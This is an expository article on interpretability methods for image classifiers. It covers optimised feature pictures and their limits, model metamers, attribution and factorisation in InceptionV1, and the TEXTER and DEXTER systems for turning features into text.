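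Photographs were more helpful than optimised pictures in every network for which the study made both. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 produced much more helpful optimised pictures than the standard version, as one would expect from its clearer features.

For two networks, the study also made the task slightly harder by taking test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which is still very high, instead of from the extreme ends of its range. Accuracy with optimised pictures dropped almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, but less far. So even when people can tell what activates a unit most, they may know little about how it responds to more ordinary images, which is another reason to look at moderate activations when testing a label.

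The two-choice task can also make people appear to understand more than they do. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking, which contain almost no information about it. Accuracy should have fallen to the chance level of 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably because participants could still use the low-activation images to rule out one of the answers.

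The new baselines reverse the order of the two networks. In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer is about 26 above its own. Small differences between networks in such studies therefore mean little. The advantage of photographs over optimised pictures is better supported, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed a single strongly activating image and no low-activation ones.

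Colin and colleagues propose two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating wrong answers. In one, participants click on the place in a new photograph where they expect a feature to respond. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The study analysed responses from 377 people about sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100, the best network, a classifier trained with labels, scored 86. DINOv2, a newer and more capable network trained without labels, scored 71.

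People nevertheless felt most confident when describing DINOv2's features, so confidence in an interpretation is poor evidence that it's right. The study can't show how much the optimised pictures contributed, because participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and maps of the active areas together.

Features were also easier to interpret in networks where they responded to small, well-defined areas. Across the six networks, this property had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship like this among individual units in their 2023 data. Six networks are too few to be conclusive, but viewers can at least see where to look when the active area is small.

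### Different images with the same activations

Even a complete record of a layer's activations may not determine what the image looks like. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using images they call model metamers. The name comes from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical.

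To make a metamer, they started with white noise x and a photograph p, and changed the noise to reduce the distance

‖A(x) − A(p)‖

where A is the list of all activations in one layer, and they scaled the distance to make it comparable between images. They kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of two random photographs match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Because each layer computes its output from the one before, two images that match in one layer also match in all later ones.

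People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs and were easy to recognise. Recognition declined from layer to layer and was close to chance (about 6%) for the last ones. Many of those images looked like noise, although the network responded to them as it did to the original photographs.

The pattern held for all ten standard classifiers in the main experiments. It also held for networks trained without labels and for two trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training made the late metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than photographs. Adding a smoothness penalty also helped, though less than adversarial training.

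A dog photograph and a speckled image can produce nearly the same activations late in a network. When an optimised picture of a late unit looks like a clear dog, this is partly because the constraints on the optimisation favoured that image over many others that would activate the unit just as well. Early layers discard much less information, so their activations narrow down the possible images far more. But this applies to whole layers. A single early unit responds to only a small part of what its layer represents, so a picture of one fur detector isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

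Feather and colleagues also found that metamers people couldn't recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too. This suggests another easy check, at least for class pictures, which is to show the picture to a second network with a different design. If that network also recognises a pug, the picture depends less on the quirks of the first.

### Comparing pictures and photographs layer by layer

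If a picture of a class explains how a network recognises real members of that class, the two should activate similar units along the way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on InceptionV1. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class, with an average similarity of s
- two photographs of different classes, with an average similarity of d
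- a photograph and an optimised picture of the same class, with an average similarity of v

They then placed the pictures on a common scale:

score = (v − d) / (s − d)

A score of 1 means that the picture is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another. A score of 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are. If s is 0.5, d is 0.3 and v is 0.32, the score is 0.1.

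The similarity scores were close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, a generated picture of a cat produced activations no more like those of a cat photograph than a pizza photograph did. Similarity rose only in the last third, closer to the class score that the picture was made to increase. Counting from conv2d0 to mixed5b, the first two thirds end at about mixed4c, so they include many of the detectors for animal parts and heads.

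Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how a network processes natural images. Their conclusion is hard to dismiss for class pictures made with this method. A picture that appears to show how InceptionV1 recognises cats may score highly through features quite different from those the network uses for real cats.

The test implies much less about pictures of early units. It used only pictures made for the last layer, where each unit's correct answer is known because it is the class. A class unit has the whole network beneath it, so there are many possible ways to raise its score. A conv2d2 unit has only two convolutional layers beneath it and covers 19 pixels. In the first layer, the best patch is the unit's kernel, so there is no other way to raise the score.

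The test may also work poorly in the lowest layers. Two photographs of cats are probably only slightly more alike there than a photograph of a cat and one of a pizza, because photographs of any subject contain all kinds of edges and colours. If so, s and d are nearly equal, and a score of 0 means little. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good picture could differ from photographs in its low-level features. They regard the mismatch in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, as the real failure.

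A fair test for an early unit would compare its picture with small patches of photographs, not whole animals. For a mixed3b unit that detects parting fur, one could take the patches that activate it most and a random set of other patches, then compare the activations each set produces in conv2d2 and mixed3a, the layers that feed the unit, with those the optimised picture produces. If the picture's activations were much closer to those of the top patches than to those of the random ones, that would suggest that the picture activates the unit in the same way as real fur does. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a trustworthy picture must pass such a test, but that passing doesn't prove a picture trustworthy.

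### Two units with the same maximum

Better optimisation can't remove every problem, because a picture shows a unit's behaviour at only one extreme. Suppose someone knows exactly which images activate a unit most and least, and the activation for each. If they guess the halfway value for every other image, they will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting activations from these two extremes can guarantee a smaller maximum error. Such a method can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

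A small example shows why. Let x be the proportion of an image that is covered in fur, and consider two units with the activations

f(x) = x⁹ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)⁹

| Proportion of fur | First unit, f | Second unit, g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.613 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | 0.387 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units output 0 when an image contains no fur and 1 when fur fills it, so their optimised pictures could be identical. But the first unit responds only when nearly the whole image is furry, while the second responds strongly to a small patch of fur. Knowing that activation always rises with the amount of fur doesn't distinguish them, because this is true of both.

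The exceptions are too simple to be of much use. The extremes are enough if the activation is the same for every image, or if each image is a single number and the activation is a linear function of it. Knowing that the activation can change only slightly between similar images may also help.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that pictures are usually misleading. Participants who reached 82% in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment clearly learned something from the pictures. Researchers can also look at more than the maximum. In the example, one image that is half fur would tell the two units apart, and photographs with moderate activations can serve the same purpose for a real unit.

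The image that most strongly activates part of a model may be far from any ordinary image. In Bladon and Bent's tests of TRIBE v2, an existing model that predicts brain activity, optimised images activated the modelled face region about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face. They interpret these images as exaggerated stimuli rather than typical faces. Likewise, a picture optimised to activate a dog unit may have more eyes or sharper fur than any real dog.

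Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who can alter a network can make its feature visualisations misleading while barely changing its performance on photographs. Feature visualisations alone are therefore not a reliable way to audit a network from an untrusted source.

They still consider feature visualisation useful for exploring a network. They advise using it to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other evidence, such as dataset examples. Fel and colleagues also recommend it as a complement to other methods.

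Exploration matters because some units detect things that nobody would think to look for. The high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, for example, initially confused Olah and colleagues. Once they had a hypothesis, they could test it with the methods used for curve detectors, including synthetic images that were detailed on one side and smooth on the other.

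## Turning the pictures into explanations people can read

A picture of a floppy-ear detector shows what activates the unit most, but it doesn't explain why the network called a particular photograph a Labrador. A reader also needs to know where in the photograph the unit was active and how much it raised the score for "Labrador retriever". Descriptions in words let people search thousands of units, compare them and argue about them.

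### A puppy, a kitten and two labels

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combined pictures of units in InceptionV1 with information about where in an image those units were active and how much they contributed to the output. Their comparison of two labels uses a photograph of a dog and a cat. In a blog post of the same title, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) show a puppy and a kitten and compare the evidence for "Labrador retriever" with the evidence for "tiger cat".

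The first step is to build what the article calls a semantic dictionary. For each position in the photograph, it lists the most active units, strongest first, with each unit's optimised picture beside its activation. The reader sees a floppy ear, a dog's snout or a patch of fur, rather than just reading that unit 538 is slightly active.

The next step estimates how much each unit contributed to a class score S_c:

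contribution = a_k(i, j) · ∂S_c / ∂a_k(i, j)

This is the activation of unit k at position (i, j), multiplied by the rate at which the score rises with that activation. Suppose a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 4, and each extra unit of activation adds 0.5 to the Labrador score and subtracts 0.25 from the tiger cat score. The unit then contributes 2 to "Labrador retriever" and −1 to "tiger cat".

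Adding up these contributions over all units gives a heatmap of the important places, but doesn't show what the network detected there. The article's interface instead adds them up over all positions in mixed4d, which gives the important units. To show where a unit was active, it displays a heatmap of the unit's activations when the reader points at its picture. The reader can then see that the network detected a floppy ear, and that the ear made "Labrador retriever" more probable.

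That still leaves too much to read. Mixed4d has 528 units at 14 × 14 positions, or more than 100,000 activations for one photograph. The article therefore also groups units that tend to be active in the same places, using non-negative matrix factorisation:

a_k(i, j) ≈ Σ m_g(i, j) · u_g(k), summed over groups g

Here m_g is a map of where group g is active and u_g is its mixture of units, and neither contains negative numbers. For the puppy and the kitten, six groups in mixed4d make these contributions:

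| Group | To "Labrador retriever" | To "tiger cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.26 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

Groups 1 and 2 provide nearly all the evidence for the Labrador over the tiger cat. Groups 5 and 6 favour the tiger cat, though group 6 does so mostly by lowering the Labrador's score. Group 4 supports both labels about equally, so it doesn't help separate them, but a heatmap for the Labrador alone would show it as evidence for that label. Group 3 lowers both scores, especially the cat's.

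The groups belong to this one photograph, and another photograph needs a new factorisation.

### How far to trust a contribution

Multiplying activation by gradient fails to measure a unit's contribution where the score has levelled off. Suppose the score is min(1, a + b) and units a and b both have an activation of 1. Slightly changing either activation leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero, and so are both contributions. Yet removing both units would lower the score from 1 to 0.

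Integrated gradients, a common alternative, averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual activations. In this example it gives each unit half the credit. A path that first raises a and then b would give all the credit to a, so the result depends on the path. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges this problem. It argues that attribution between neighbouring layers is safe because the step between them is almost linear. It also says that, in the team's experience, attribution from high-level features to the output has been more consistent than attribution from pixels.

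Weakening a feature and running the network again is a more direct test. *SALVE* did this with features from a sparse autoencoder in a ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes. One photograph contained both a church and a golf ball, and the network answered "church". The edit multiplied each weight w in the final layer by

max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is how strongly the feature feeds the activation that w acts on, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the church feature changed the answer to "golf ball". Across the test set, it cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes.

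Another feature responded to towers, both on churches and on old petrol pumps shaped like columns. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but barely changed accuracy on churches, probably because the network can recognise a church from plenty of other evidence. "Tower" is a fair description of the feature in both cases, but it helps explain the network's decision mainly for petrol pumps.

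### Pictures as names

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a unit's picture as a symbol for the unit, in effect a name. The picture lets people recognise the unit when it comes up again, but doesn't tell them everything about it.

The article uses pictures rather than words for this because words lose detail. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them, but the label "floppy ear" would fit them all. Some familiar sights have no common name, such as the column of glitter where sunlight hits rippling water, and a network may also learn features for which people have no concept.

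On this view, a detector doesn't have to be flawless. Unit 143 of mixed4a can still be called a "fur" detector even though a spoon activated it, and the article suggests that such misfires can be interesting in themselves.

This defence is reasonable for pictures in a diagram, where a reader mainly needs to tell one unit from another, but it doesn't justify drawing conclusions from the pictures. Someone who knows unit 55 of mixed4e by a picture of a cat won't expect it to respond to cars, although it does.

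### Where the words come from

The simplest way to describe the pictures is to look at them and write down what they show. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* names groups of units this way, with labels such as "Dogs on leash" in mixed4c, "Dog snouts" in mixed4d and "Cat fur" in mixed4e.

Comparing several people's descriptions of a feature shows how much a label depends on who writes it. Salient ImageNet is a collection in which people judged whether a classifier's features belong to the object or merely accompany it. Five people described what its *feature 964* picks out in photographs of chihuahuas. All five mentioned the eyes, one added the ears, and one noticed that the response spreads into the background. They all rated their confidence 4 or 5. Because they were describing chihuahuas, we can't tell from their agreement whether the feature also responds to a pug's eyes or to dark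 buttons.

Network Dissection scores how much the area a unit highlights overlaps with hand-marked areas. Its results are repeatable, but the label depends on its list of concepts, as with the probable whisker detector labelled "cat". Suppose a whisker unit highlights 1,000 pixels, 900 of them on cats, and cats cover 8,000 pixels. Its score for "cat" is 900 / 8,100, or 0.11, well above the threshold of 0.04. If someone added "whiskers" to the list, covering 1,500 pixels of which the unit highlights 850, that label would score 850 / 1,650, or 0.52, and would replace "cat" even though the unit had not changed.

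Image-text models such as CLIP remove the need to mark areas by hand. They can compare the images that activate a unit with any list of phrases and pick the closest match, but they will pick one even when no phrase on the list fits.

A captioning system writes its own phrase instead of choosing one from a fixed list of concepts. MIT CSAIL's *dino vits8 imagenet* page shows captions such as "Stripes" and "Dots outlining objects" for units of a vision transformer, next to human annotations. A fixed list would be unlikely to include the second. But a caption based only on strongly activating images may describe something that merely appears alongside the feature.

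A language model can go further by running experiments if it has tools to make or edit images and measure a unit's response. Such an agent could, for example, run the covered-snout test on unit 409 of mixed4b and revise its description of the unit. In introducing a framework for automated interpretability, Razgar cites 2024 work in which models describe single units, but objects that such descriptions are too narrow for judging how a whole network behaves.

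| Source of the words | Main strength | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| People | Can notice the unexpected | Describing only the examples shown |
| Network Dissection | Repeatable measurement | Choosing the nearest concept on a fixed list |
| Image-text model | Works with any phrases | Choosing a phrase when none fits |
| Captioning system | Can write new phrases | Describing something that accompanies the feature |
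| Agent | Can test its own description | Testing too few alternatives |

### Translating the deciding features into text

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, start from one photograph and explain one decision. Their method, TEXTER, works as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the classifier and rewrite its final activations as features of a sparse autoencoder.
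2. Estimate each feature's contribution to the predicted class with integrated gradients, and keep the six largest.
3. Use MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave in the image, to make a picture that maximises the sum of those six features.
4. Cut six random patches from the picture, mostly near its centre and each about a quarter of its width. This reduces the influence of MACO's repeated patterns.
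5. Translate the classifier's activations for each patch into CLIP's activations.
6. Compare the results with a list of phrases, average the similarities over the six patches, and give the three best phrases.

Step 5 is needed because the classifier and CLIP represent images with different lists of numbers. The translation is a linear formula, Wf(x) + b, where f(x) stands for the classifier's activations. Training chooses W and b to minimise

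‖Wf(x) + b − E(x)‖²

averaged over a fifth of the ImageNet training photographs, where E(x) stands for CLIP's activations for the same photograph.

An earlier method, Text-To-Concept, applied the same translation to the whole photograph. For one photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", it returned "cushions", while TEXTER returned "whisker spots". For another photograph, labelled "person", Text-To-Concept returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

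Yamauchi and colleagues checked the pictures from step 3 by feeding them back to the classifier and counting how often it gave the same answer as for the original photograph. The test covered 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Network | Same answer, without autoencoder | Same answer, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
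| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

The autoencoder makes the method usable for transformers but somewhat worse for convolutional networks. It has eight times as many features as the layer has activations, and it is not very sparse because it keeps the top 10% active. For ResNet-50, that means about 1,638 of 16,384 features are active, so six of them may account for only a modest part of a decision.

The tests of the words themselves are less convincing. These are the results for ResNet-50, with "Random" meaning three phrases drawn at random from the same list:

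| Test | Random | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with TEXTER's pictures | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| Match with the original photographs | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Class score as the described areas appear | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| Class score as the described areas disappear (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |

TEXTER did best on the first test, but that test compares TEXTER's phrases with the pictures it used to choose them. Text-To-Concept did best on the second, as one would expect from a method that describes whole photographs. The last two tests are more independent. A separate model finds the area that matches each phrase, then one test gradually adds that area to a blank image and the other gradually removes it from the photograph, while both track the class score. TEXTER did best on both tests for all five networks, though it beat random phrases by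 only 0.01 to 0.04 when areas were added.

Random phrases do so well because nearly everything on a list for "cat" is plausible for a cat, whatever the classifier used. GPT-3.5-turbo writes 100 phrases from the name of the predicted class, and a second model, which is also given the photograph, adds 30 more. If the classifier relied on something that neither model included, the list would have no phrase for it. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that the area tests can't distinguish between descriptions such as "cat body" and "striped pattern", which cover much the same pixels.

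Comparing networks on the same photograph avoids part of the problem, because their phrases all come from the same list. For a Bedlington terrier, ResNet-50 and the standard transformer gave phrases about the coat, such as its silver-grey colour, while DINO ViT-S/8 gave "sheep-like face" and "narrow muzzle". The list can't explain that difference, but one photograph isn't enough to show that the networks differ in general.

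### Searching for words with an image generator

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order: it searches for words first, then uses them to generate pictures. It needs no photographs, only the classifier and several ready-made models.

The search starts with a sentence template, "a picture of a … with … and …". A longer version has six blanks. BERT, a language model, fills the blanks, Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes an image from the sentence, and the classifier responds to the image. Backpropagation then carries the gradient from the classifier back through the image generator and the language model to a list of 768 numbers placed in front of the sentence, which are the only values the search adjusts.

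A choice between words has no gradient, because there is no word halfway between "lake" and "harbour". DEXTER works around this with the Gumbel-softmax, which selects one word but still passes a usable gradient back to the probabilities of all the candidate words.

The search minimises

Σ ℓ(n_k) − Σ log s_i(y_i)

In the first sum, n_k is the response of a target unit, and ℓ(n) is −n for a unit inside the network and −log n for a class probability. In the second, y_i is the word for blank i with the best average response so far, and s_i(y_i) is the probability BERT gives it. The second sum is necessary because the gradient is very weak after passing through the whole chain. For "patio", one search moved from "head" and "book" through "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio".

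Carnemolla and colleagues tested the sentences on 30 ImageNet classes with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. People had judged all five of the classifier's most important features to be part of the object for half the classes, and all five to be spurious for the other half, meaning that the features tend to appear with the object but aren't part of it. The researchers generated 100 images from each sentence, and the score is how many of them the classifier assigned to the intended class.

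| Prompt | Spurious features | Features of the object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| ChatGPT's description | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| DiffExplainer's captions | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |
| DEXTER without the second sum | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |

Where the classifier relies on the object itself, DEXTER's sentence is hardly better than the class name. Its advantage comes from the spurious classes, where the extra words can describe the surroundings that the classifier depends on. For example, none of the classifier's five most important features for the spurious class "dog sled" includes a sled. Scores varied widely between classes, so the averages over 15 classes are rough.

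A test with a known answer gives stronger support. Waterbirds is a collection of images in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. The eight words DEXTER found all describe backgrounds rather than birds: "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for the land-bird class, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for the water-bird class.

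### What a text prompt leaves out

Zhou and colleagues object that steering an image generator with text creates an information bottleneck. The images can show only those aspects of a feature that the prompt can express.

BERT's vocabulary limits how much information can pass through DEXTER's bottleneck. The vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so one blank can carry at most log₂ 30,522, or about 14.9 bits, and six blanks about 89 bits. The generator adds detail, but that detail comes from its training and from random noise, so it provides no further information about the feature. If two floppy-ear detectors respond to different degrees of droop but lead to the same sentence, they also lead to the same range of images, and generating more images would not separate them.

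A user study by Carnemolla and colleagues is consistent with this objection. They asked 100 people how generated images resembled the areas of real photographs that a feature responds to. People more often saw a similarity of meaning or context in DEXTER's images, and of shape, texture or colour in those of DiffExplainer, which steers the generator with adjustable numbers instead of readable words. Texture and shape are most of what there is to describe in early features such as fur and curves.

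Any explanation in words loses something, so the objection is a reason to write the description after the image is made, not to leave it out. An image made directly from the feature can show details that its caption omits, and a reader can go back to the image to look for them, but DEXTER's images may lack those details too.

### Fluent and wrong

DEXTER can also write a report on a class. It makes 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class, and a language model captions each one. A second copy of the model then uses the captions to describe what the classifier relies on and whether it is biased.

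For the class "rifle", the most prominent cue in the report was "individuals in dark clothing". When Carnemolla and colleagues added this cue to the prompt "a picture of a rifle", the classifier recognised 17 fewer images out of 100, even though people who carry rifles often wear dark clothes.

They ran this test on the reports for all 30 classes. Adding the cue raised the score in 20 classes, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in three, and the average rose from 64.7 to 81.1. The seven unchanged classes had already reached 100, so even a good cue couldn't raise their scores. An increase doesn't always show that the classifier uses the cue. The prompt "a picture of a hockey puck" produced no recognised images and the version with a cue produced 79, but the cue may only have helped the generator draw a scene with a puck in it. Adding a different plausible cue to the same prompt would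 be a useful control.

Another report was harder to fault from its text alone. Carnemolla and colleagues trained a classifier to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using a collection with too many men in the younger group. The report on the younger group listed a possible bias towards certain skin tones first, one towards idealised facial features second, and a "slight focus" on men third. The researchers had introduced only the imbalance between men and women. The other two may have come from the image generator or from patterns the language model had learned about what reports on bias usually contain. People who had been told about the imbalance still gave the report an average of 4.2 out of 5 for identifying it.

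Some of Yamauchi and colleagues' phrases describe things a photograph can't show. For a box turtle, one of the networks' explanations was "burrowing behavior". A classifier of still images can't detect burrowing, though it may well respond to loose soil around a shell. "Soil around the shell" would be a better label because someone could test it by changing the background.

### A template for a label

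A useful label needs four entries. Here they are for unit 143 of mixed4a, the fur detector whose first picture looked like a dog's head:

| Entry | Unit 143 of mixed4a |
|---|---|
| What activates it | Furry texture, including dog fur |
| What else does | A spoon of similar colour and texture |
| How strongly | Strongly even without eyes or a head; eyes may add a little |
| What was tested | A single picture, a diverse batch and real photographs; not covered parts, the input weights or removal of the unit |

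The third entry should give numbers where possible, on a scale that lets readers compare them. "Cat faces reach 100% of the highest activation found, car fronts 80%" is far more informative than "cats and cars". The entry should also include activations on ordinary images.

To explain a decision about one photograph, the label must also give where the unit was active and how much it contributed to the chosen class and to its closest rival. For the puppy and the kitten, a complete label for a floppy-ear unit would give where on the puppy's head it was active, how much it contributed to "Labrador retriever" and to "tiger cat", and how much each score changes when the unit is switched off.
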